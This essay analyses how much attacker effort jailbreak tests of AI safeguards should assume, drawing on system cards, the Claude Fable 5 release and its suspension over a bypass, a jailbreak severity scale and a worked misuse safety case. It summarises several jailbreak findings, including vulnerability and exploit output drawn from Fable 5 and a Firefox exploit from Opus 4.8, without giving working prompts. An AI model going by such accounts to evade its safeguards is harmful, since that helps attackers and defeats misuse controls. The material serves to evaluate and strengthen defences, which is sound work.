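Someone who obtains a finished jailbreak doesn't have to search for one. The 10-minute result gives a rough idea of the work that remains, since most of that attack already existed. If the finder of the seven-hour jailbreak shared it with 100 people, the search time would average about four minutes per person. A complex attack may still take some skill to apply to each new question, and the developer may block it before many people can use it. But publishing the jailbreak could cut the time needed to jailbreak the second model from hours to minutes without any change in the model.

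The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is therefore most relevant to a capable group starting from scratch. For novices, a better measure would be how long working jailbreaks circulate before the developer blocks them.

### Red-team effort in OpenAI's system cards

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both describe jailbreak testing by four private organisations, but neither gives the number of hours experts spent on it.

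| | GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of private testing | More than a month | Not given |
| Hours of expert work | Not given | Not given |
| Extra access | The monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels | Feedback on blocking at different stages |
| First test of a jailbreak | Forbidden output on several examples | Gains in what the model will do against policy |
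| Next test | Long cyber tasks | Whether the model keeps its abilities |
| Result | OpenAI fixed all findings before launch | No qualifying jailbreak |
| Automated search | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | About 200,000 GPU-hours, a partial count |

The cards describe access in some detail but give much less information about skill. OpenAI says that these organisations have tested many of its models, improve their methods from one launch to the next, and combine human experts with automated tools. It doesn't say how many people took part, what qualifications they had, or what ended the testing. Access to GPT-5.6 began on 3 June and OpenAI published the card on 9 July, so the launch date may have set the limit, and any search still under way then would be censored.

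The amounts of automated search can't be compared directly either. The figure for Astra covers one measured part of the work and counts only the computation used by the model under attack. OpenAI also says its attacking programs have become more efficient, so a GPU-hour (one hour of work by one AI chip) achieves more than it used to.

Even a huge automated search is a poor substitute for skilled people. The search on GPT-5.6 used 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 80 years on a single chip. With the safeguards running, the best universal jailbreak it found initially let the model solve 10.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's fixes reduced this to 0%. Yet the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round, and these appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact.

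The private organisations' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak for Astra is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on how many hours they spent, which is not reported. If they found none in 50 hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate of jailbreaks would be about one per 17 hours, compared with one per 1,700 hours if they found none in 5,000. OpenAI also searched for new techniques itself, with privileged access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, and found further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. It then added measures against them.

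## Claude Fable 5 before and after release

Once a developer releases a model, anyone with an account can attack it. The release of Claude Fable 5 is an unusually well-documented example. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and announced that testers had found no universal jailbreak. Within three days, outsiders had reported bypasses and Anthropic had withdrawn the model because of a US government order.

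Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and some other sensitive areas. When they flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic said in its launch post that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The dispute that followed was about the cybersecurity safeguards.

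### Testing before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models is the main record of the tests. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to stop every attack. It planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

Most testers worked from a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier Opus models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill. A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to complete one task, while a universal jailbreak unblocks most or all of them.

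| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty, run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
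| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days on one attack, about five on another | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single questions |
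| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

In the launch post, Anthropic said the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in "over 1,000 hours of testing". This figure is an estimate based on the 100,000 public attempts, and the system card gives it as "on the order of 1,000 hours". It implies 36 seconds per attempt, close to the 44 seconds per chat in Anthropic's public demo of February 2025. But the bounty's tasks could take many steps, so participants may have spent longer. If the estimate is right, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak gives a 95% upper bound of about one per 330 hours. Anthropic's first bounty in 2024 supported a stricter bound of one per 1,000 hours.

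Those 1,000 hours were also spent on a different model. The private bounty targeted Fable 5, but it was so small that it would have had a 96% chance of producing no jailbreak if its submissions had succeeded as often as the public attempts (one in 50,000). Participants in both bounties couldn't automate attacks through an API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, but paying customers could do both after release.

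Anthropic does not state the prize amounts for the bounties, but it switched the private bounty to hourly pay to keep participants engaged in such a hard challenge. The stopping rule for bounty hunters predicts that people will leave when successes are this rare.

The AI Security Institute's experts took only a few hours to get the model to answer single harmful questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The unnamed partner had got no answers to the same kind of question with 30 public jailbreaks, but its evaluation was static, while the institute's experts could adapt. With about two more days, the experts sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. Their testing was still under way at launch. The institute warned against comparing these times with its results for other models, because it had been adapting its methods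 to long tasks within a short testing window.

Trajectory Labs produced arguably the most serious jailbreak in the system card, an attack that got Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. The five days in the table cover only adapting the attack to the launch version of the safeguards. Trajectory Labs had developed it earlier, on a previous version.

Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8 with their usual safeguards, compared with 5% against Fable 5. The attacker and its budget stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the new safeguards were stronger. The size of the improvement is less certain because Anthropic had trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red teamers, so the classifiers may detect that style of attack better than others.

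Anthropic's main claim also depends on what "universal" means. In a footnote to the launch post, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets someone use a model "as if its safeguards were not present". In the post itself, it claimed only that outside organisations had found none "on long-form agentic tasks so far". A jailbreak that worked on a wide range of single questions might have counted as universal in a test that used only single questions. Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic left out the qualification about long tasks and wrote that testers had spent "thousands of hours in total". The published durations, apart from the public bounty's, come to a few weeks of work, so most of the remaining hours must come from testing by Anthropic, the US government and others whose hours are not public.

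### From release to withdrawal

The day after release, a red teamer publicly claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Eduard Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, so a user could easily mistake its output for Fable 5's, although Anthropic notifies users when this happens. SecurityWeek also explained that overcoming the model's own refusals does not switch off the classifiers.

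Researchers at Amazon reported a bypass with much larger consequences. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of their report and, on the afternoon of 12 June, sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

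The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with an improved classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

### The dispute over Amazon's finding

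Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. A user whose request triggered the classifier might therefore have received much the same answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic also argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop.

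The White House objected mainly to Anthropic's response to the jailbreak. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, who wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak. Sacks said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". He thought it was inconsistent for an AI safety company to defend itself by calling the jailbreak minor.

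Anthropic's account differs. It said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had presented only verbal evidence. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at the company, that Amodei spoke with officials after they had said they would impose the controls. These accounts leave it unclear whether Anthropic had a real opportunity to fix the bypass first.

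Outside experts disagreed about whether there had been a bypass. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. By her account, the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* instead describes the finding as a jailbreak that drew out cyber capabilities the model was not supposed to provide. Moussouris had read the report because Anthropic, a party to the dispute, shared it with her, though that doesn't make her wrong.

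The disagreement is partly about what a safeguard is for. Any answer it should have blocked is a failure if its purpose is to enforce a rule, but an answer attackers could get elsewhere hardly matters if the purpose is to keep new capabilities from them. Anthropic relied on the second view, but its later list of cybersecurity uses shows a weak point in its position. The list puts finding vulnerabilities that other models can find in a low-risk category, but it puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block. The exploit demonstration therefore looks like a real failure, though probably a small one, since defenders also write such demonstrations and Anthropic described everything in the report as routine defensive work.

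Anthropic's comparison with weaker models also covered only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers reported. It is good evidence that these outputs gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about whether the same technique would have exposed a vulnerability that only Fable 5 could find. Testing that would require trying the technique on harder software.

Nearly everyone who gave evidence had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic wanted its product back, and officials had an order to defend. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, but it also develops competing models. CAISI, the government centre that ran the agent-hijacking tests, may be more neutral, but this account of its researchers' opinion comes from Anthropic, the company they were assessing. Anthropic reports that they tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

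### What changed at release

Many more people could attack the model after its release. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of 200 million users had spent an hour attacking it, they would have spent 2,000 hours in total, twice the estimate for the public bounty. Most of them would have had little skill, but a larger group also contains more experts.

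Their motives were also more varied than those of the bounty participants, who earned money by completing Anthropic's tasks. A public red teamer can gain a reputation from a few striking screenshots, a company that resells a model has commercial reasons to learn what it will do, and researchers can publish a partial failure. These other groups don't need a universal jailbreak to achieve their goals.

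The target of the search probably mattered most. Before release, the headline result concerned universal jailbreaks, but after release any answer that the safeguards should have blocked could make news. Suppose attackers find a universal jailbreak once per 2,000 hours on average and a minor bypass once per 10 hours. A 1,000-hour search then has a 61% chance of missing the universal jailbreak, while a 100-hour search will almost certainly find a minor bypass. "No universal jailbreak found" and "bypassed within days" would both be true of the same system. The system card had already reported evidence that a quick bypass was likely, since the AI Security Institute had needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions.

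Anthropic's caution also created more opportunities for minor bypasses. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anyone who gets the model to answer one of these probably harmless requests can report a bypass. A developer with looser rules might have allowed the same vulnerability search, in which case the answer would not have counted as a jailbreak.

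The release was a poor test of Anthropic's prediction that the safeguards would survive several days of expert attack, because the public had access for only about three days. The suspension on 12 June cut short the search for a universal jailbreak, and the version that returned in July had a different classifier. When Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, ordinary users had been unable to look for one for more than two weeks. Nobody knows how many people attacked the model in those three days or how long they spent. Those who failed had little reason to announce it, so there is no success rate after release to compare with the one before.

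### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute persuaded Anthropic that developers and governments needed a common way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

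| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
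| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it confidential | The technique is already public |

The last two axes grade effort. Discoverability reflects how much work it takes to obtain a technique, which is close to what an expert's time to jailbreak measures. Ease of weaponization reflects how much work remains for someone who already has the technique. Scoring them separately is useful because discoverability can suddenly rise to its maximum if someone posts a secret jailbreak online.

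Capability gain can also change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero. A zero on this axis ends the assessment, whatever the other three axes show.

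Under that rule, Amazon's finding would also score CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. The draft therefore incorporates Anthropic's argument. Someone who shared Sacks's concern could reply that an easy bypass is a warning even if its first outputs are harmless, because a related technique might unlock something worse. The scale partly allows for this, since assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the risk, for example when a jailbreak has no foreseeable fix or becomes more dangerous in combination with others.

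Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to rate software flaws. Its writer considers the draft significant because leading AI developers now accept the need for such a system, not because the idea is new.

### Later versions and findings

Anthropic kept changing the safeguards after July. In August, it announced that an update had reduced biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Some questions that had needed a bypass in June no longer did, so biology bypass counts from before and after the update aren't directly comparable.

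Newer versions were not clearly more robust. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares automated attacks on a shared set of harmful requests. Attacks succeeded on 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the later Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did worst on requests involving psychological manipulation, where attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time. For exploit development and ransomware, the success rate was near zero against both versions. Extra effort gained attackers little against Fable 5.1. It was the only model tested for which a single persuasive rewording, with no feedback or search, came within a percentage point of the success rate of a full automated search.

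Outside scrutiny of the related Mythos line narrowed. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its September launch, although similar US organisations did.

Anthropic also learned more about what its monitoring had missed. In June, after the red teamer's claim, it had reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had used a bypass to produce genuinely dangerous content. That finding depended on how well it could detect misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which Claude assesses each conversation for possible harm right after answering. Since June, this method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Some of that misuse may have involved no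 jailbreak, since people can also misuse a model through requests its safeguards allow.

On Fable 5, the new method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, so if 100 in a million conversations were harmful, it would flag about 78 of them along with roughly 10,000 harmless ones. Claude therefore also gives each conversation a priority score to help human reviewers decide what to read first.

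## How much effort pre-deployment tests should assume

The outside testers of Fable 5's safeguards who reported their time each spent between about 20 hours and ten days. Whether that was enough depends on which attackers the safeguards need to stop. Some researchers want tests against the strongest possible attacker. Others would model the tests on the people most likely to misuse the model, or ask only whether misuse now takes more effort or money than other ways of doing the same harm. Another view is that any test before release will be too short, so developers should keep paying people to attack the model afterwards.

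### An attacker with no fixed budget

Nasr and colleagues think a defence should face an adaptive attacker whose computing budget is "not artificially restricted". Designers in computer security and cryptography also normally assume that the adversary knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. If a defence survives such an attacker, it is probably because the defence is strong, not because the attacker lacked resources.

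The assumption also stops people from choosing an attack budget that favours their own defence. Someone who limits the attacker to 100 attempts can pick that number because their defence holds at 100. The result will also be out of date once attackers can afford 1,000 attempts.

A defence can still count as secure if breaking it takes enough resources. Modern encryption is secure because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with a defence that a cluster of AI chips can break in 24 hours, which only delays an attacker who can afford the chips.

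No tester has an unlimited budget, so in practice the limit is what the tester can afford. Applied strictly, the standard also gives nearly the same result for every current model. CAISI notes, for example, that contestants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena found at least one successful attack on all 13 models. As with the twelve retested defences, a pass or fail result doesn't show how much effort an attack takes.

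### The attackers in the threat model

A threat model describes who the attackers are and what they want, know and can spend. A test that matches the threat model gives a usable result, because the decision to release a model concerns particular dangers. If the worst plausible attacker is one person with $30,000, a jailbreak that would take a government agency a year to find matters little. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming research has concentrated on the wrong problems and should prioritize realistic threat models.

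Realistic attackers can be strong. IAPS (2024), a think tank, urged NIST to recommend simulating "well-resourced, persistent, and highly motivated adversaries" when testing for catastrophic misuse. Few of the tests described so far came close to that. A criminal group with ten experts and several months could put in thousands of hours, far more than most testers had.

This approach depends on a threat model, and a developer that wants to release its product has an incentive to assume weak attackers. A test that matches the effort of a single attacker can also be too weak when there are many attackers. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 5,000 hours to find on average, and 1,000 people each search for 50 hours. A tester who also spends 50 hours has about a 1% chance of finding one, but at least one of the 1,000 people almost certainly will.

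### More expensive than the alternatives

Ehghaghi and colleagues reason that real attackers have limited budgets and choose methods by their financial return, so a weakness matters only if exploiting it is worth the cost. If a criminal can get the same help from an open model for $500 of work, they have no reason to attack a protected model whose safeguard costs $5,000 to break. Strengthening that safeguard further would mostly inconvenience honest users.

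Anthropic has taken a similar position on Fable 5. It thinks complete robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model, and aims to make jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". It also pointed to attackers' alternatives when it defended itself against Amazon's report, arguing that weaker models could do the same things as Fable 5.

Comparing a safeguard with the attacker's next-best alternative works well if an alternative exists. If no other tool can do what the model does, the attacker's only alternative is to give up, so bypassing the safeguard has to take more effort than the attack is worth to them. To a thief, the attack is worth a sum of money, but someone who wants to kill many people may be willing to spend everything they have.

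It is also easy to overestimate how much effort an attack takes, because attackers look for the route that takes the least work. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attack text on one open model and used it against another, which they treated as if outsiders could not inspect it. The attack achieved only 15% of its goals, but it avoided the laborious preparation on the target itself.

### A provisional result

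A company can hire dozens of testers before release, while hundreds of thousands of people may try the model afterwards. No budget closes this gap, which is a reason to treat the first test as provisional. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre see bounties for safeguard bypasses as a promising way to keep safeguards effective after release, much as reports from outsiders help keep ordinary software secure.

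Continued testing helps only if the developer can act on the results in time. After Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and would begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. A company that has published its model's weights can't deploy countermeasures to the copies people have already downloaded.

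Paying the public to look for dangerous abilities carries risks too. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) warns that accidents and the spread of harmful knowledge could outweigh the benefits as models become more capable. It favours a programme in which a third party defines dangerous capabilities and pays people who show that a model has them. A well-funded trial would cost up to $500,000 and take four months of staff time. Privately inviting trusted testers would reduce the risks further, but there would be fewer testers, and having many of them was the main advantage of testing after release.

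### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could build one from red-team results. The method combines three of the approaches above by testing against a stated threat model, comparing the result with a world without the AI model, and continuing after release.

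The developer tries to show that the model adds no more than some threshold T of expected harm, measured for example in deaths or dollars per year. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

**Measuring effort.** Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards. Red teamers then try to get useful answers from the protected model. They may reword the requests, split them up and take them in any order. They also see how each answer scored. The developer records how many requests each red teamer has fulfilled after each hour of work.

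Banning red teamers' accounts would waste their time, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds hours to their recorded effort. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure to account for illegal methods that testers can't try, such as using someone else's identity.

The developer combines the individual records into a curve and extends it beyond the hours tested. The curve, E(r), gives the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards. E(r) is a random variable because some attackers will be quicker than others.

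Experts estimate the number of attempts to cause harm per year (a), the average damage from a successful attempt (D), how long people keep trying before giving up, and their chance of success after t weeks without the model. Tests of the model's abilities indicate how much higher that chance would be with an unguarded version (p_pre(t)) and how many requests a novice would make per week (Q).

**Combining them.** Without safeguards, making r requests takes r/Q weeks. With safeguards, the same progress takes an additional E(r) weeks, so the chance of success with the protected model, p_post, satisfies

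p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The safeguards leave the value of the answers unchanged and delay the attacker, and some attackers will give up during the delay. The expected harm is a × D × the average chance of success across people with different amounts of patience. The developer calculates this for the protected model and for a world without the model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. (The paper's formula for a world without the model contains p_pre, apparently a misprint.)

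The developer releases the model only if the added harm is below the threshold T. Afterwards, red teamers keep searching for jailbreaks for months at a time and may look on social media and black markets, as attackers would. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues describe this limit as arbitrary. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over T, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans.

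### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 20 novices a year attempt some kind of attack. Fourteen give up after 4 weeks of full-time work, five after 16 weeks and one after 48. With an unguarded model, the chance of success after t weeks is (t/100)². Without the model, the same progress takes five times as long. Each success causes $1 billion of damage, and the developer's threshold is $20 million of added damage per year.

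A novice with the unguarded model makes ten requests a week. Red teamers find that getting each request past the safeguards takes 12 hours, so ten requests add 120 hours, or three 40-hour weeks, and a week's progress takes four weeks. A novice who keeps trying for 48 weeks gets as far as they would have in 12 weeks with the unguarded model, and their chance of success falls from 23.04% to 1.44%.

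| | No model | Unguarded model | Safeguards, 12 hours per request | Safeguards, 4 hours per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after 4 weeks (14 people) | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Success after 16 weeks (5 people) | 0.10% | 2.56% | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| Success after 48 weeks (1 person) | 0.92% | 23.04% | 1.44% | 5.76% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.015 | 0.381 | 0.024 | 0.095 |
| Added damage per year | None | $366 million | $9 million | $80 million |

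If red teamers estimate that an attacker needs 12 hours per request, the model adds about $9 million of expected damage a year and the developer can release it. But if the red teamers were bored and a determined attacker would need only 4 hours, the true figure is $80 million, four times the threshold. Overestimating the required effort by a factor of three would have led the developer to underestimate the added damage by a factor of nine.

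Persistence matters as much as speed. The one person who works for 48 weeks accounts for about 60% of the expected successes under either set of safeguards. With the stronger safeguards, one more person like that each year would raise the added damage from $9 million to $14 million. Nobody has good data on how many such people exist, and expert surveys can only partly make up for that.

Clymer and colleagues note that red teamers may get bored, or may hold shares in the developer and prefer not to delay a release. In their example, contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Bounty participants earn money only for requests they fulfil. None of the red teamers should gain from the model's release. These measures are sensible, but the bounty results described earlier suggest that only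 a large bonus will keep skilled people working on a problem that might have no solution.

The developer can also make the test easy for the red teamers, so that errors are more likely to overstate the risk. Immediate scores help them, as they did in Anthropic's public demo. Letting them seek answers in any order also helps, because a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. It is hard to know whether such advantages offset a lack of motivation.

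Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It treats attempts as independent and assumes that attackers would make the same requests of a model with safeguards as of one without. It also applies only to harms that take many requests over days or weeks, because a developer can't respond in time to an attack that needs only a few answers and takes an afternoon. The calculation still shows which measurements matter, and the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says the calculation's main benefit is that developers can set thresholds on measured effort and so decide in advance what result would stop a release.

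### Where the answers part

Much of the disagreement about effort comes from different beliefs about what happens after someone finds a jailbreak.

Testers could reasonably match a typical attacker if every attacker had to find their own bypass, but not if **one discovery spreads to many users**. Suppose the safeguards in the example have a universal jailbreak that takes 200 hours, or five weeks, to find. The 14 people who give up after 4 weeks never find it, but the person who lasts 48 weeks finds it with 43 weeks left and has an 18% chance of success. The added damage is $231 million a year if everyone searches alone. If someone publishes the jailbreak, it rises to $366 million a year, the same as with no safeguards, until the developer blocks the technique. The threat model for novices then has to include the most skilled person who might publish, which is a strong reason to hire testers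 far better than the expected attackers.

**Detection and bans**, by contrast, increase the effort an attack takes. Suppose attackers lose an account after every five requests and need 40 hours to get a new one. Bans then add 8 hours per request, which raises the figure for the weaker safeguards in the example from 4 hours to 12. A test that allows unlimited attempts without consequences would not measure this added effort. Scale AI's *Rethink Red Teaming* argues for testing whole systems, including how they monitor users over time and how quickly they are repaired. But bans do little against prompt injection, since the attacker may not need an account. Attackers can also practise on an open model and use the protected one only when they are ready.

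AI also **reduces the effort an attack takes**, and nobody has measured how quickly. If it halved the time per request every six months, the 12 hours in the example would fall to 4 in about nine and a half months, and the model would have crossed the developer's threshold well before then. Any test tied to a budget therefore needs an expiry date. Comparing the model with alternatives can mislead in a different way. As open models improve, attackers can do more without the protected model, so a developer could truthfully report that its model adds less risk each year even as the number of successful attacks rises.

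The **severity of the worst outcome** has a limited effect on the required effort. With $1 billion of damage per success, the safeguards in the example must take attackers about 9 hours per request to get past if damage is to stay under the threshold. With $10 billion, they must take about 15. At 16 hours, using the protected model is as slow as working without it, so the model gives attackers no advantage at any level of damage. Severity has a larger effect on the damage that goes unnoticed when a red team overestimates the effort. If it measures 16 hours and the truth is 4, that damage is $80 million a year in the milder case and $800 million in the worse one. Severe harms therefore justify a wide margin for error, with stronger testers and longer tests before release. If the harm could also happen within days, repairs after release would come too late.

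Comparing costs and running a bounty is probably enough for a chatbot that might write insulting poems. There is a much stronger case for searching far harder than the expected attackers would when a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, though that search will also have a limit.

### Official guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's guidance describes a process more than an amount of work. The process has five steps, and the institute provides a template for developers to fill in. First, a developer states what its safeguards must prevent, which threat actors it is considering and what assumptions it is making. Second, it lists its safeguards, including maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. Third, it gathers evidence from red teaming, static evaluations and automated attacks, and uses third parties to collect or check the evidence. Fourth, it plans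 regular reassessment. Fifth, it decides whether all this is enough. The institute encourages developers to share the final justification with outside reviewers and to publish a version, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

The institute's summary of these principles gives no minimum number of hours, which makes sense because threat models differ so much. Without a minimum, a developer could follow every step with a short test, as long as it was willing to defend that choice to reviewers.

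The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more specific. Its safety chapter is for companies whose general-purpose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The Commission describes this group as small. Companies that sign the code commit to drawing out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, which is the threat-model approach. They also commit to testing their safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and to testing in more depth if the decision to accept a risk depends heavily on those safeguards.

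The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks and methods. That is 160 hours for one person working full time. If that person finds no universal jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on the rate of finding one is about one per 53 hours. If ten people find none, the bound is about one per 530 hours. The period also has to cover designing, debugging and analysing the tests, so fewer hours would go to attacks.

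Testers should receive enough computing power, staff and engineering support, and suitable access to the model, which may include a version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives examples of suitable qualifications, such as a relevant PhD or three years of experience in the field. Companies must normally use independent outside evaluators as well. If they can't find qualified ones after an early search, they may go ahead without them but must account for the extra uncertainty. The code does not mention bonuses or any other way to motivate testers.

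Another part of the code does specify a budget for outsiders who try to break into a company's systems, for example to steal a model. It describes a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Ten people would work about 5,200 hours in three months, more than three times what ten testers could do in 20 business days. The code sets no comparable budget for jailbreakers. Some would surely be weaker than this group, but a state or a rich criminal organisation might not be.

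A US executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a government-managed review window and classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. The government can have access for up to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes this as a workable starting point but acknowledges that some will dispute the length. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval.

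Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the American maximum is close to the European example of a suitable minimum. Ten full-time testers could work roughly 1,700 hours in that window, and if they found nothing, the upper bound on the discovery rate would be about one universal jailbreak per 560 hours. The government could hire more testers, but they could not make up for the lack of an idea that takes one person three months to develop. The government also has to measure the model's capabilities in the same period. Anthropic has promised designated government partners early access to its models and their safeguards, with staff to help, so setup should take up less of the window.

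Little is known about how the government uses the time. The Center for American Progress writes that the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August 2026 but declined to publish it. Unless officials release their methods, readers will learn little about a model's robustness from a statement that it passed the review.

### What a report must state

Guidance can leave the amount of effort open if test reports fully describe the effort testers used. Readers can then judge whether the test fits the attackers they worry about. The table lists the minimum a report should describe, with entries from an imaginary test.

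| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | How many people or programs, and how skilled | Six people with at least two years of jailbreaking experience, two of them biologists |
| Pay | Wages, prizes and any stake in the result | $150 an hour, plus $20,000 per universal jailbreak, and no shares in the developer |
| Hours | Total, spread across people, and how anyone measured them | 640 logged hours, from 80 to 130 each |
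| Attempts | Number made by people and by programs | 3,000 by hand and 38,000 automated |
| Access | Version tested, feedback, and whether bans applied | Final safeguards, no classifier scores, bans switched off |
| Knowledge of the defence | What the attackers knew about its design | A written description of the classifiers, but not their training data |
| Success standard | What counted, over which goals, and who judged | Half the detail of an unguarded model on all ten questions, marked by two experts |
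| Stopping rule | What ended the search | An end date fixed in advance |

Anthropic's account of its first bounty on Constitutional Classifiers comes fairly close to this standard. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra does not, because it leaves out how many hours the outside testers worked.

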